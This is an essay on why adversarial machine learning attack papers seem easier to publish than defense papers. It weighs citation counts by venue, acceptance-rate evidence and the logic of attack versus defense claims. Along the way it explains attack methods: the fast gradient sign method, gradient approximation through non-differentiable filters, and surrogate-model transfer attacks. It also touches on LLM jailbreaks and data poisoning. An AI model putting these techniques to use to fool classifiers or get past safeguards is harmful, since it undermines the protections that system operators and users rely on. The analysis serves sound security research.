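# Why adversarial attack papers are easier to publish than defense papers

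## Attack papers, defense papers and what "easier to publish" means

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine learning systems fail, and of how to build systems that withstand such attempts. An attack paper's main contribution is a way to make a system fail, or evidence that it can fail. A defense paper's main contribution is a way to prevent, detect, limit or rule out such failures. Many people think attack papers are easier to publish. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) sets out part of the reasoning, and *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues for a version of this view. But "easier" can mean several things, and evidence that attack papers are easier to publish in one sense often doesn't show that they are easier in another.

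### One altered photograph

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "panda". It reads the photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each color at each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a neural network classifier called GoogLeNet and worked out, for every number in a picture, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would push the network further from the right answer. Then they moved every number in the harmful direction by about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture still looks like the same panda to a person, but the network labels it "gibbon" with high confidence.

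Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, fits on one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows how the error changes with each pixel value, the sign function keeps only the direction of that change, up or down, and ε is the size of the step.

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes are enough to fool a model. A simple model multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, then raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε increases the total by ε·m·n. Each change is too small to see, but a color photograph 224 pixels on a side has about 150,000 inputs, so the total increase can be large.

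The altered panda is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong. Whether it counts as a valid attack depends on the threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes threat models in these terms. In the panda case, the goal was any wrong label, whereas a "targeted" attack aims for a particular one. The attacker knew everything about the network, including the weights, which are needed to compute the gradient directly. This is called white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit images and read the answers. The panda's attacker could change every number in the picture, but none by more than ε. For small test images, a common limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale.

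The limit matters because an attacker without one could swap in a photograph of a real gibbon, and the classifier would be right to label it a gibbon. Carlini and colleagues observe that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. By contrast, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that researchers working on large language models almost always let the attacker type anything.

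Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a model still gets right under the worst change the threat model allows. Finding the worst change exactly usually takes too much computation, so researchers run strong attacks and report the accuracy that remains. That figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it.

The best-known way to raise the score is adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs that are generated during training and labeled correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the digits they had altered with the fast gradient sign method, and the adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9%. Later researchers used stronger attacks during training and applied the method to harder images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 robust models on CIFAR-10,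 a standard set of small photographs. The most robust model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, but only 75.28% under attack at the 8/255 limit, which allows changes of at most eight brightness steps. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered images, so the robust model gives up some accuracy when there is no attack.

The digit result is limited because the test used the same quick attack as the training. A more demanding test is an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defense with knowledge of how it works. Suppose a defender puts a filter in front of the classifier that rounds every pixel value to a coarse grid. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow, and the defense looks strong. An attacker who knows about the filter can run the image through it as usual but compute the gradient as if the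 filter did nothing. The resulting direction is good enough because the filter barely changes the image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this technique, which works on many defenses that hide the gradient without removing the weakness.

### Kinds of attack paper and kinds of defense paper

A new-domain attack paper presents the first attack of a known kind on a new task, data type or model. Once researchers knew that adversarial attacks could make image classifiers fail, others asked whether the same was true of other systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists a number of these extensions. For example, Carlini and Wagner made a recording that closely resembled an existing one but that a speech-to-text system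 transcribed as whatever text they chose.

Other papers offer a stronger attack on a known target. The fast gradient sign method left room for stronger attacks because its inventors built it for speed. Kurakin and colleagues replaced its single step with several smaller ones and got better results, as Carlini and Wagner recount in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Carlini and Wagner's own attack searches for the smallest change that still fools the network. Such papers show that networks already known to fail do so more often, after a smaller change, or against an attacker who knows less.

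A third group of papers breaks a named defense. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference and defeated six completely and one partially. A paper of this sort has to attack the defense within the limits the defense claims to handle. If a defense claims to withstand changes up to a certain size under one measure of distance, Carlini and colleagues insist that fooling it with changes under a different measure may be useful research but is not a break. The groups also overlap. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack was a stronger attack on ordinary networks and also defeated a defense called defensive distillation.

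Defense papers differ in the evidence they offer. An empirical defense is supported by tests against known attacks, without a proof. Adversarial training is the main example. The 75.28% above comes from such a test and measures how often a standard set of four attacks failed.

A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack inside a stated threat model succeeds on a given input. In randomized smoothing, one of the methods that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most frequent label. If that label leads by enough, a theorem guarantees (up to a small, chosen probability of error from the sampling) that no change below a certain total size could alter the outcome. Formal verification instead uses a solver to check the network's arithmetic directly, which is slow and scales poorly to large networks.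 Either guarantee covers only the particular images somebody has checked, and the guaranteed robustness tends to be modest. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues judged that the best defenses without proofs often had orders of magnitude more estimated robustness than the provable ones, though without a proof those estimates could be too high.

### Four meanings of "easier"

To say that one kind of paper is easier to publish than another can mean any of the following:

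- It is cheaper to produce, in researchers' time, computing and money.
- Reviewers are likelier to accept it once its authors submit it.
- Papers of that kind are more numerous in print.
- Later work is less likely to overturn it.

People switch between meanings of "easier to publish", most often from the number of papers published to the odds of acceptance. The number published is the number submitted multiplied by the acceptance rate. In a hypothetical case where researchers submit 300 attack papers and 100 defense papers, and reviewers accept 20% of the attack papers and 30% of the defense papers, 60 attack papers and 30 defense papers are published. There are twice as many attack papers, even though each defense paper had a better chance of acceptance.

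An empirical defense can also pass review at a top conference and later be broken. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses that had passed review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, and circumvented all of them. Nearly all of the original papers had included some kind of adaptive attack, so they were not careless by the standards of the day. The team chose defenses that illustrated different ideas, not a random sample, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defenses in general.

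Certified defenses have roughly the opposite profile. They are hard to produce because authors often have to design the network around the proof technique, but if the proof is correct, no attack can push robustness below the certified level. Critics can still argue that the threat model is too narrow to matter, though that would not invalidate the proof.

How hard it is to break a named defense depends heavily on the target. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen image-era defenses, only careful use of existing ones. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicts that this pattern will not repeat for language models, because they are expensive to run and current attacks on them are inefficient, which will leave many researchers without the resources or the incentive to test other people's defenses.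 If that is right, a paper that breaks a language model defense takes a lot of resources to produce but is still very hard to overturn, since other people can rerun a working attack on a fixed model.

A stronger attack on a known target can supersede an earlier one without showing that the earlier paper was wrong. The fast gradient sign method is now too weak to test a defense on its own, but it did fool GoogLeNet. Rando, in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, complains that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safeguards, are turning into "a new ImageNet competition", a reference to the long contest over scores on one image benchmark. A jailbreak paper can be surpassed within months even if everything in it is true. None of the four meanings of "easier" covers how much the paper taught anyone.

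### The argument in premises

With those distinctions in place, the usual explanation for attack-heavy publishing comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. An attack needs one success, and a defense must exclude all of them. An attack paper makes an existential claim, that at least one allowed change fools the model. A defense paper makes a universal claim, that no allowed change does, at least for the inputs it claims to protect. This premise mainly supports the durability meaning: a single counterexample refutes the universal claim, while any number of later failed attacks leaves the existential claim true. It also gives some support to the idea that attacks are cheaper to produce, because finding one failure is usually less work than searching for all of them.

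2. Reviewers hold papers to those different claims. They ask the authors of an attack for a demonstration, and they ask the authors of a defense for reasons to believe that attacks nobody has tried would fail as well. This supports the acceptance meaning.

3. Novelty is easier to show for attacks. A known method counts as new when it works on a new target, and every newly released model is a new target. This supports the acceptance meaning, and also the numerical one, since it keeps up the supply of possible papers.

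4. Attack experiments cost less. This supports the cheaper-to-produce meaning directly. It supports the numerical meaning indirectly, because the same budget then pays for more submissions.

5. Therefore attack papers are easier to publish.

The argument depends on the premise about reviewers more than it seems to, because logic alone does not determine which papers are accepted. If reviewers asked only for tests against a few standard attacks, the difference between showing that one attack works and showing that all attacks fail might not affect acceptance rates. It would instead appear years later, when other papers refuted the published defenses. The premise about logic applies most to empirical defenses, whose tests never establish the universal claim, and much less to certified defenses, whose proofs establish it for the inputs they cover. The premise about novelty fits attacks in new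 domains well but fits breaks of named defenses rather poorly, since someone must first have published the defense.

The conclusion is ambiguous about "easier", but it most naturally means that more attack papers get published, because lower effort per paper raises the number of submissions and friendlier reviewers raise the share accepted. This reading depends on an unstated assumption that researchers choose their topics at least partly by the effort required and the odds of acceptance. Someone could also accept the premises about logic and effort but reject the other two. They would then expect attack papers to take less effort, be more numerous and be harder to refute, but to have no better chance than defense papers once under review.

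## What counts of published papers show

Of the four meanings of "easier", the numerical one is the simplest to check, because it only requires counting attack and defense papers. Zhang did so in May 2026 and found 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper. Attack papers probably do outnumber defense papers overall, but the ratio depends heavily on which surveys are included, and several of the largest machine learning conferences publish slightly more defense papers. The counts also can't show whether reviewers favor attacks, because conferences don't publish how many papers of each kind they reject.

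### How Zhang counted

Zhang collected the works cited in 16 systematization papers, rather than searching a publication database, and labeled them by hand. Systematization papers, or SoKs (for "systematization of knowledge"), organize and assess earlier work on a topic. Thirteen of the 16 had appeared at USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) or the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Their topics range from speech recognition to the guardrails that try to stop jailbreaks of language models.

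Zhang counted each paper as an attack or a defense according to its main contribution, and papers that mainly evaluated a known attack counted as attacks. The labels were based on the title and the SoK's description of the work, and on the abstract if those were unclear. A paper containing both an attack and a defense was labeled according to whichever dominated. Surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers with no dominant side formed a third group, which Zhang left out. Zhang does not report how often two people labeling the same paper would agree.

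Many papers appear in several bibliographies, so Zhang merged entries whose titles matched apart from capitalization, punctuation and extra spaces. That left 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers. The yearly counts are similar until about 2015. Attack papers outnumber defense papers from 2016, with the widest gap in 2021. The gap narrows after 2022, but Zhang cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this, because SoKs take a long time to write and review and so cite few recent papers.

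Zhang then added ordinary surveys on subjects such as deepfakes, model stealing and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data). The fifteen that gave a usable ratio averaged 2.15 attack papers per defense paper. The lowest ratio, 0.31, came from a survey of defenses against membership inference, and the highest, 5.13, came from a survey of jailbreaks.

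The average ratio of 2.15 attack papers per defense paper overstates the imbalance, because averaging ratios gives extra weight to surveys that lean heavily toward attacks. If one survey cites five attacks and one defense, and another cites one attack and five defenses, the totals are equal, but the ratios of 5 and 0.2 average 2.6. Zhang's 15 surveys cite 627 attacks and 374 defenses in total, a pooled ratio of 1.68, and the median ratio is 1.81. The average also leaves out a survey of machine unlearning, which is the removal of particular data from a trained model. Zhang's appendix lists 14 attack papers and 68 defense papers for that survey but no ratio. Including it lowers the average to 2.03 and the pooled ratio to 1.45. These totals may also count popular papers several times, because Zhang recorded only the number of papers in each survey and could not merge duplicates.

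### How much one survey can move the total

The appendix to Zhang's paper gives the number of attacks and defenses in each SoK. The first row below is Zhang's total, and the other rows are recalculated from the appendix without merging duplicates.

| What goes into the count | Attack papers | Defense papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 SoKs, duplicates merged | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16 SoKs, duplicates left in | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
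| Without the SoK on black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the SoK on certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |
| Anti-facial-recognition labels reversed | 752 | 598 | 1.26 |

The SoK on black-box attacks, by Suya and colleagues, cites five defense papers and 172 attack papers, which is more than a fifth of all the attack citations. The SoK on certified robustness, by Li and colleagues, cites 162 defense papers and 19 attack papers. If Zhang had included only the first, attack papers would have led by almost two to one. With only the second, the totals would have been nearly tied.

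Merging duplicates removed 18% of the attack citations but only 8% of the defense citations, which lowered the ratio of attack to defense citations from 1.40 to 1.24. The sample contains two SoKs on recovering training data from the updates shared in federated learning, where many parties train one model together, and two on copying a model without permission. SoKs on the same kind of attack will tend to cite the same attack papers, which may explain part of the difference.

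The last row of the table reverses the attack and defense labels for one SoK, which cuts the ratio from 1.40 to 1.26. This SoK covers tools that people use to keep facial recognition systems from identifying them. Zhang counts these tools as attacks because they make a recognition system fail, but to the people who use them, they are a defense of privacy.

Zhang argues that the imbalance is not due to a few outliers, and reports that 11 of the 16 SoKs cite more attacks than defenses. The appendix appears to show 12. The median ratio of attacks to defenses in the SoKs is about 1.8, close to the median for the ordinary surveys.

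As Zhang observes, the five most attack-heavy SoKs are each about a class of attack or evasion, and the defense-heavy ones tend to be about a defensive method, such as differential privacy (adding noise so that a model reveals little about any one person's data). The large majority of attack-heavy SoKs may therefore mean mainly that people wrote more SoKs about attacks. That could itself be a sign that there are more attack papers to survey, but it is weaker evidence than 12 independent measurements would be. Four of the SoKs have fairly neutral subjects: security and privacy in general, interactions between defenses and risks, explainable machine learning, and quantum machine learning. Together these cite 196 attack papers and 176 defense papers, a ratio of 1.11. Choosing those four takes some judgment, and four is a small number, but the result suggests that much of the lead in attack citations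 comes from the choice of topics.

Counts by other researchers also depend on how papers are counted. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reviews more than 80 papers on poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. About 54% of the research covers only attacks, 35% only defenses and 11% both. That makes 1.5 attack papers per defense paper if the mixed papers are excluded, and 1.4 if they are counted on both sides.

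*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers work up to August 2026 in a newer field, the security of robots and other physical systems that large AI models help to control. It grades each record by how directly it concerns such systems, and the core group contains 50 attacks and 36 defenses, a ratio of 1.39. The full list is nearly even, with 58 attacks and 61 defenses, because it includes 22 defenses but only three attacks from neighboring areas such as autonomous driving. Including them is sensible, since a defense built for one system may well carry over to another, but the totals alone would suggest that researchers on robot security had no preference for attacks. Liu and colleagues caution that such counts measure research attention, not how likely an attack is in the real world.

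Keywords are an even rougher guide, because one paper can list several of them and a defense paper may well list "adversarial attack". *Learning representations of learning representations* (González-Márquez and Kobak, 2024) collected the 24,445 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2024 and tallied their author-chosen keywords. "Adversarial attack" or its plural appears 227 times, "adversarial defense" 50 times, and "adversarial training", which is also a defense, 217 times. The two defense keywords together appear 267 times, more than the attack keywords, although attack keywords outnumber "adversarial defense" alone by more than four to one.

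### Security conferences, machine learning conferences and vision conferences

The differences between conferences are larger than the overall imbalance. In Zhang's SoK sample, 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers come from security venues, a ratio of 2.10. AI venues supply 332 attack papers and 297 defense papers, a ratio of 1.12. The individual conferences differ as follows:

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defense paper |
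|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| AAAI | AI in general | 0.71 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |

The vision ratios are probably too high. A ratio of exactly 17 probably comes from very few defense papers, perhaps just one, and a few more would lower it sharply. The sample also includes Suya and colleagues' long list of black-box attacks, many of which target image classifiers.

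Attack papers do not outnumber defense papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, though the SoK on certified robustness, with its 162 defense papers, may account for part of that. The result is still hard to reconcile with any simple claim that attack papers are easier to publish, since these are among the most sought-after venues for machine learning research.

Zhang reads the venue figures as evidence of a publication norm in security research that favors attacks. That may be right, but authors also choose where to submit, and Zhang's figures don't separate their choices from those of reviewers. Someone who has found a way to steal a model from a phone has an obvious audience at USENIX Security, while someone with a new training method that makes image classifiers more robust may prefer a machine learning conference. If defense authors mostly submit to machine learning conferences, security conferences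 will publish mostly attacks even if their reviewers treat both kinds of paper alike.

### The missing acceptance rates

A count of citations mixes numbers of submissions with acceptance rates, as any count of published papers does, and adds the surveys' own choice of what to cite. If every cited paper had gone through review, the relation would be

cited attacks / cited defenses = (s_A / s_D) × (r_A / r_D) × (c_A / c_D)

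where s is the number of papers submitted, r the share that reviewers accept and c the share of accepted papers that the surveys cite, with A for attacks and D for defenses. Zhang measured the left side. The middle factor on the right is the one that matters for whether attack papers have an easier time in review, and the measurement can't isolate it.

If the surveys cite attack and defense papers at the same rate, a ratio of 1.24 could mean that researchers submit equal numbers of each and reviewers accept attacks at a 24% higher rate. It could equally mean that researchers submit twice as many attacks and reviewers accept them at only 62% of the rate for defenses. The ratio is even harder to interpret because Zhang's corpus includes preprints, which authors can post without a reviewer's approval. Zhang acknowledges that the figures reflect how surveys represent the field, not its total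 output, and suggests a larger study built on an independent bibliography. Such a study would no longer depend on which papers surveys cite, but it would still omit rejected papers.

Most conferences keep their rejected papers private. ICLR is the main exception. It publishes the full review record after its decisions, including the text of rejected submissions, whereas NeurIPS releases the records of accepted papers only (*Bias at the Borderline*, 2026). Acceptance rates for attack and defense papers could therefore be calculated for ICLR, but no published study appears to have split the submissions this way. Researchers have used the records for many other purposes. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, grouped 36,113 ICLR submissions into 113 topics to find papers that changed the direction of later work. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives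 Paper Acceptance?*, examined how acceptance at ICLR relates to disagreement among reviewers, authors' replies, the timing of submission and the quality of the writing, but not to the type of paper.

Some studies give acceptance rates by topic. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) has a category for adversarial machine learning at ICLR 2020, but it combines attacks and defenses, since its search terms include "adversarial attack", "poison" and "backdoor" along with "adversarial training" and "certified robust".

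*What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a direct answer. It sorted the 2,558 submissions to ICLR 2020 into 99 clusters, some nested inside others, by the words in their titles, abstracts and keywords. The cluster with the highest acceptance rate was "Black-Box Adversarial Attacks", at 53.33%, compared with 26.5% for the whole conference. This is weak evidence that reviewers like attacks, because the cluster may be tiny. A rate of 53.33% could mean as few as eight acceptances out of 15. If each paper had the average chance of acceptance, a group of 15 would do that well by luck about one time in 40, and one or two such results among 99 clusters would be no surprise. A cluster built from words may also contain defenses against black-box attacks. The paper reports no matching rate for a cluster of defenses, so even a real advantage for this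 group might apply to adversarial machine learning as a whole.

González-Márquez and Kobak reached a different conclusion about ICLR. They placed the abstracts from 2017 to 2024 on a map, with similar texts close together, marked which papers the conference had accepted, and saw no systematic differences in acceptance between subfields. Their data cover eight years instead of one, but someone looking at a map could easily miss a gap of several percentage points between the acceptance rates of attack and defense papers. The two kinds of paper would sit close together on the map because they share so much vocabulary.

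The conferences' own statistics group papers by topic at most and don't separate attacks from defenses. Okhravi and Pöpper (2025), in *NDSS’25 Statistics*, report that NDSS, one of the four main security conferences, accepted 211 of 1,311 submissions in 2025, or 16.1%. Security of machine learning, AI and language models was the largest topic among both accepted and rejected papers. In a commentary for NDSS (2025), Pöpper adds that the topic's acceptance rate was not the highest and suggests that a fashionable subject may attract work of mixed quality. ICLR's retrospective on its 2026 review process gives only totals, not figures by type of paper. The call for papers for the 2026 edition of IEEE SaTML lists "novel attacks on machine learning" and "novel defenses for machine learning" as separate topics, so its organizers could perhaps calculate an acceptance rate for each, but no such figures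 seem to be public.

Somebody could fill this gap with fairly little work, because González-Márquez and Kobak have already labeled 870 ICLR submissions up to 2024 as being on adversarial topics. If reviewers accept 20% of one kind of paper and 30% of the other, a study needs roughly 300 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. The ICLR record is probably large enough to detect a difference of that size, but not one of two or three percentage points. Reviewers' decisions are also noisy. Huang cites a NeurIPS experiment in which two committees reviewed the same 166 submissions and disagreed on about a quarter of them.

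Such a study would also need a rule for handling withdrawn papers. ICLR reports accepting 5,355 papers for 2026, or 27.4% of all 19,525 valid submissions. Authors withdrew 5,042 of those submissions, many presumably after seeing poor reviews. Among the 13,763 papers that received a decision, the acceptance rate was 38.9%. If authors withdraw attack papers more readily than defense papers, or the reverse, the kind with the higher acceptance rate could depend on which rate the study uses.

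### Other reasons for more attack papers

Attack papers could outnumber defense papers even if no one prefers them. One reason is that a single weakness can support many attack papers. An image classifier that fails after small pixel changes will fail under several methods of finding those changes, and each method can be the subject of a paper. One defense may stop all of these methods. A defense that stops a white-box attacker also stops a black-box one, if both are allowed to make the same changes. The 172 attacks and five defenses in the SoK on black-box attacks are therefore a poor measure of how much protection exists, since much of the relevant work on defenses doesn't specifically mention black-box attackers.

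Defense papers multiply in the same way, however. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes many variations on adversarial training. One adjusts the size of the change for each training image, another reuses old changes to save computing time, and a third alters the labels as well as the images. So it is unclear how much repetition on the attack side explains the counts. Finding out would require counting distinct weaknesses and ideas for fixing them, which is much harder than counting papers.

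Companies' secrecy is another possible reason. A company that sells access to a model has good reason to protect it, but little reason to tell attackers how. An outside researcher who breaks the same model has a result to publish. In discussing this explanation, Zhang cites an SoK by Nayan and colleagues on stealing models that run on people's own devices. For several categories of threat, Nayan and colleagues were "not aware of industry defense solutions". That could mean either that no defenses existed or that companies had built them without disclosing them.

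Secrecy surely has some effect on the counts, but nobody has measured it. Companies can also keep attacks secret, by fixing the failures they find in their own systems without publishing them. Secrecy raises the share of attack papers only if companies hide more defense work than attack work. This seems likely, because outsiders can attack a commercial model but only its owner can build a defense into it. If so, AI systems are better protected than published papers suggest, and some of the shortage of defense papers has nothing to do with reviewers.

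### A field that disliked attack papers

Computer architecture, the design of processors and other hardware, is a counterexample. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Simha Sethumadhavan and Adrian Tang of Columbia University described "a distaste towards attack papers" among researchers in architecture and computer systems. Colleagues gave them the sense that people considered attacks "brutish and not constructive", and more than one respected researcher had asked whether finding a bug counted as computer science. The post is undated but describes an attack from 2017 as recent.

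Sethumadhavan and Tang disagreed with their colleagues. Their examples include researchers who took control of a car's brakes through its internet-connected parts. The bug was of a familiar kind, but the attack showed that the manufacturers had made the design mistake of not separating the car's core controls from the parts that outsiders could reach. Sethumadhavan and Tang also proposed standards for judging attack papers. The best papers reveal a new class of vulnerability, though these are rare. An attack can also earn credit if it needs little access or preparation, runs automatically, affects many people or teaches students how a system works. Their standards also call for researchers to warn the manufacturer before they publish.

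Their evidence is thin. They call it a "statistically insignificant sample of colleagues", and it concerns attacks on hardware, not on machine learning models. But an attack on a chip also needs to succeed only once. If that alone made attack papers easy to get accepted, architecture reviewers should have welcomed them too. The reviewers' reported dislike of attack papers suggests that acceptance depends a good deal on what a community regards as a contribution.

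Some groups of reviewers seem to be harsher than others, even within a single security conference. Payer (2019), a member of the NDSS 2020 program committee, looked at 53 submissions on software and systems security that he had wanted to review. Six of them (11%) were accepted or invited to make major revisions, compared with about 18% for the conference as a whole. He thought that reviewers in his own area were too hard on one another's papers, while people in other areas looked for reasons to accept. The sample is small enough for chance to explain the gap, and Payer warns that his selection was biased. Still, if the specialists who review defenses are harsher than those who review attacks, defense papers could fare worse without any rule favoring attacks.

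Sethumadhavan and Tang's own work also suggests how researchers might divide their papers between conferences. Their 2017 attack, published at USENIX Security, used the system that adjusts a chip's voltage and speed to break the part of the device that everything else relies on for security. A 2015 attack, which spied on a computer's activity through a web browser, appeared at ACM CCS. The fix that browser makers adopted resembled one from a 2012 paper at ISCA, an architecture conference. If hardware researchers routinely submit their attacks to security conferences and their defenses to architecture conferences, security conferences will have a high share of attack papers partly because reviewers elsewhere reject attacks.

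## One success against every possible failure

The usual explanation starts from the premise that an attack needs to succeed only once, while a defense must prevent every attack from succeeding. This is true of the two kinds of claim, and it explains why tests can show that a model fails but can't show that it is safe. It applies less well to papers, because some defense papers prove their universal claims and some attack papers make universal claims of their own. One such attack claim was refuted within five days in June 2026.

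### The two claims and the bounds they give

Let f be a classifier, x an image and y its correct label. Let S(x) be the set of all images that the threat model lets an attacker put in place of x. If the attacker may change every number in the image by at most ε, then S(x) contains every image whose numbers all lie within ε of the original. The two claims are:

Attack: for some x′ in S(x), f(x′) ≠ y.

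Defense: for every x′ in S(x), f(x′) = y.

Each claim is the negation of the other, so for any one image exactly one of them is true. One altered image is enough to prove the attack claim, and anyone can check it by confirming that the image lies in S(x) and running the classifier once. A list of harmless images proves the defense claim only if it covers all of S(x), which is enormous. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and at the 8/255 limit each can take up to 17 values (the original, eight steps up or eight steps down), which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of one photograph.

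Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the defense claim is true. Every successful attack shows that the claim is false for some images, so attacks put an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a network correctly classifies all 1,000 images in a test set when they are unaltered. Attack A breaks 400 of them, so robust accuracy is at most 60%. Attack B breaks 350, which alone would give a bound of 65%. But the two attacks succeed on partly different images, and together they break 550. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 45%, because an attacker can use whichever method works on a given image. A third attack might lower this bound by breaking some of the remaining 450 images, but it can't raise it, because the claim has already been shown false for the other 550.

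Defenses don't combine this way. Suppose one network withstands every allowed change on 300 images and another does so on a different 300. Someone who runs both still has to decide which answer to trust when the networks disagree, and the attacker can target that decision too.

Proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy. If someone proves for 300 of the 1,000 images that no allowed change makes the model misclassify them, robust accuracy is at least 30%, whatever attacks people invent later. The true figure then lies between 30% and 45%, and the gap is the 150 images that nobody has broken or proved safe.

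Researchers who propose an empirical defense want to show that robust accuracy is high, but their experiments can only set an upper limit on it. When an attack on a particular image fails, the failure shows only that this attack found no adversarial example, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

### Why random trials don't help

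Engineers often show that something is reliable by testing a random sample. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in 1,000 trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%. So if a classifier labels an image correctly after each of 1,000 random changes within the limit, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such changes fool it.

That result helps predict how well the classifier will work with a noisy camera, but not how well it will withstand an attacker who searches for changes that fool it. The attacker needs only one adversarial version of a photograph, and a CIFAR-10 photograph would still have about 10³⁶⁸⁰ of them even if only one allowed change in 10¹⁰⁰ fooled the classifier.

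The simple model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain the panda result shows roughly how much searching helps. With n inputs and weights of average size m, a deliberate change of ε per input moves the total by ε·m·n. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about ε·m·√n if the weights are all the same size. For a color photograph with 150,000 inputs, √n is about 390, so a deliberate change has roughly 390 times the effect of a typical random one. Suppose the model errs only when the total moves 20 times as far as a random change typically moves it. No feasible number of random trials would reveal a failure, but an attacker would succeed with about a twentieth of the permitted change.

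Testing a defense against 20 published attacks is much more demanding than testing it with random noise, but those attacks are not a random sample of future ones. An adaptive attacker will design the next attack to exploit whatever the first 20 missed.

### Why neural networks are hard to defend

This asymmetry between attack and defense claims applies to any system, but Goodfellow and Papernot gave two reasons why it is especially hard to show that a neural network withstands every possible attack.

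Their first reason is a lack of theory. An attacker finds an adversarial example by solving an optimization problem, adjusting the image within the limits to raise the network's error. For a neural network this problem is non-convex, so the error can have many separate peaks, and mathematicians have no good tools for describing where they are. This makes it hard to prove that a defense has removed every peak that matters. The lack of theory hinders the attacker less, because the attacker can use any sufficiently high peak, while the defender needs to know the height of the highest one.

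Their second reason is that a secure model has to give good outputs for every possible input. Models normally work well on only a tiny part of those inputs, such as the kinds of photographs people take, and ordinary test scores measure performance only on that part.

Goodfellow and Papernot also describe a thought experiment about a defense that appears to work. Suppose the owner of a classifier sets it to return only the most likely label instead of a list of probabilities. As with the filter that rounds pixel values, the attacker then has no gradient to follow, but the classifier still mislabels every image it mislabeled before. The attacker can train a second network to imitate the first, find adversarial examples for the copy and try them on the original, where they very often work. Goodfellow and Papernot compare such defenses to a game of "whack-a-mole".

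They wrote in 2017 that nobody knew whether defense was hopeless in theory or whether the best strategy would favor the defender. They considered the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm beats any other on new data when averaged over all possible datasets. The theorem doesn't imply that all algorithms are equally vulnerable to adversarial examples, because it applies only if researchers assume nothing about the problem, and research on adversarial examples assumes that small changes to an image don't change its correct label. They also noted that defenders already had guarantees in differential privacy, where the protection holds whatever the attacker knows or can do.

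### What Herley proved

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues more generally that the set of computer systems that will avoid bad outcomes is "untestable". A break-in shows that a system is outside the set, but no observation can show that a system is inside it, because a system with a clean record may simply not have been broken yet.

The main result concerns claims that some measure X is necessary for security, meaning that every secure system has X. Refuting such a claim would require a secure system without X, but no observation can show that a system is secure, so none can refute the claim. Herley mentions using a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't refute the rule that passwords must be longer, because someone could still guess the password tomorrow.

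The claim that X is sufficient for security means that every system with X is secure, so one successful attack on such a system refutes it.

Most defense papers make claims that can be refuted, so Herley's result doesn't count against them. A paper claiming that its method stops every allowed change is claiming that the method is sufficient, and a single adversarial example would prove it wrong. The unfalsifiable claims are that a measure is necessary and that a system is insecure in the sense that someone will eventually break it. An attack paper that breaks a particular model has verified its claim. If it also claims that no model can be secure without adversarial training, no observation of real-world outcomes could refute that.

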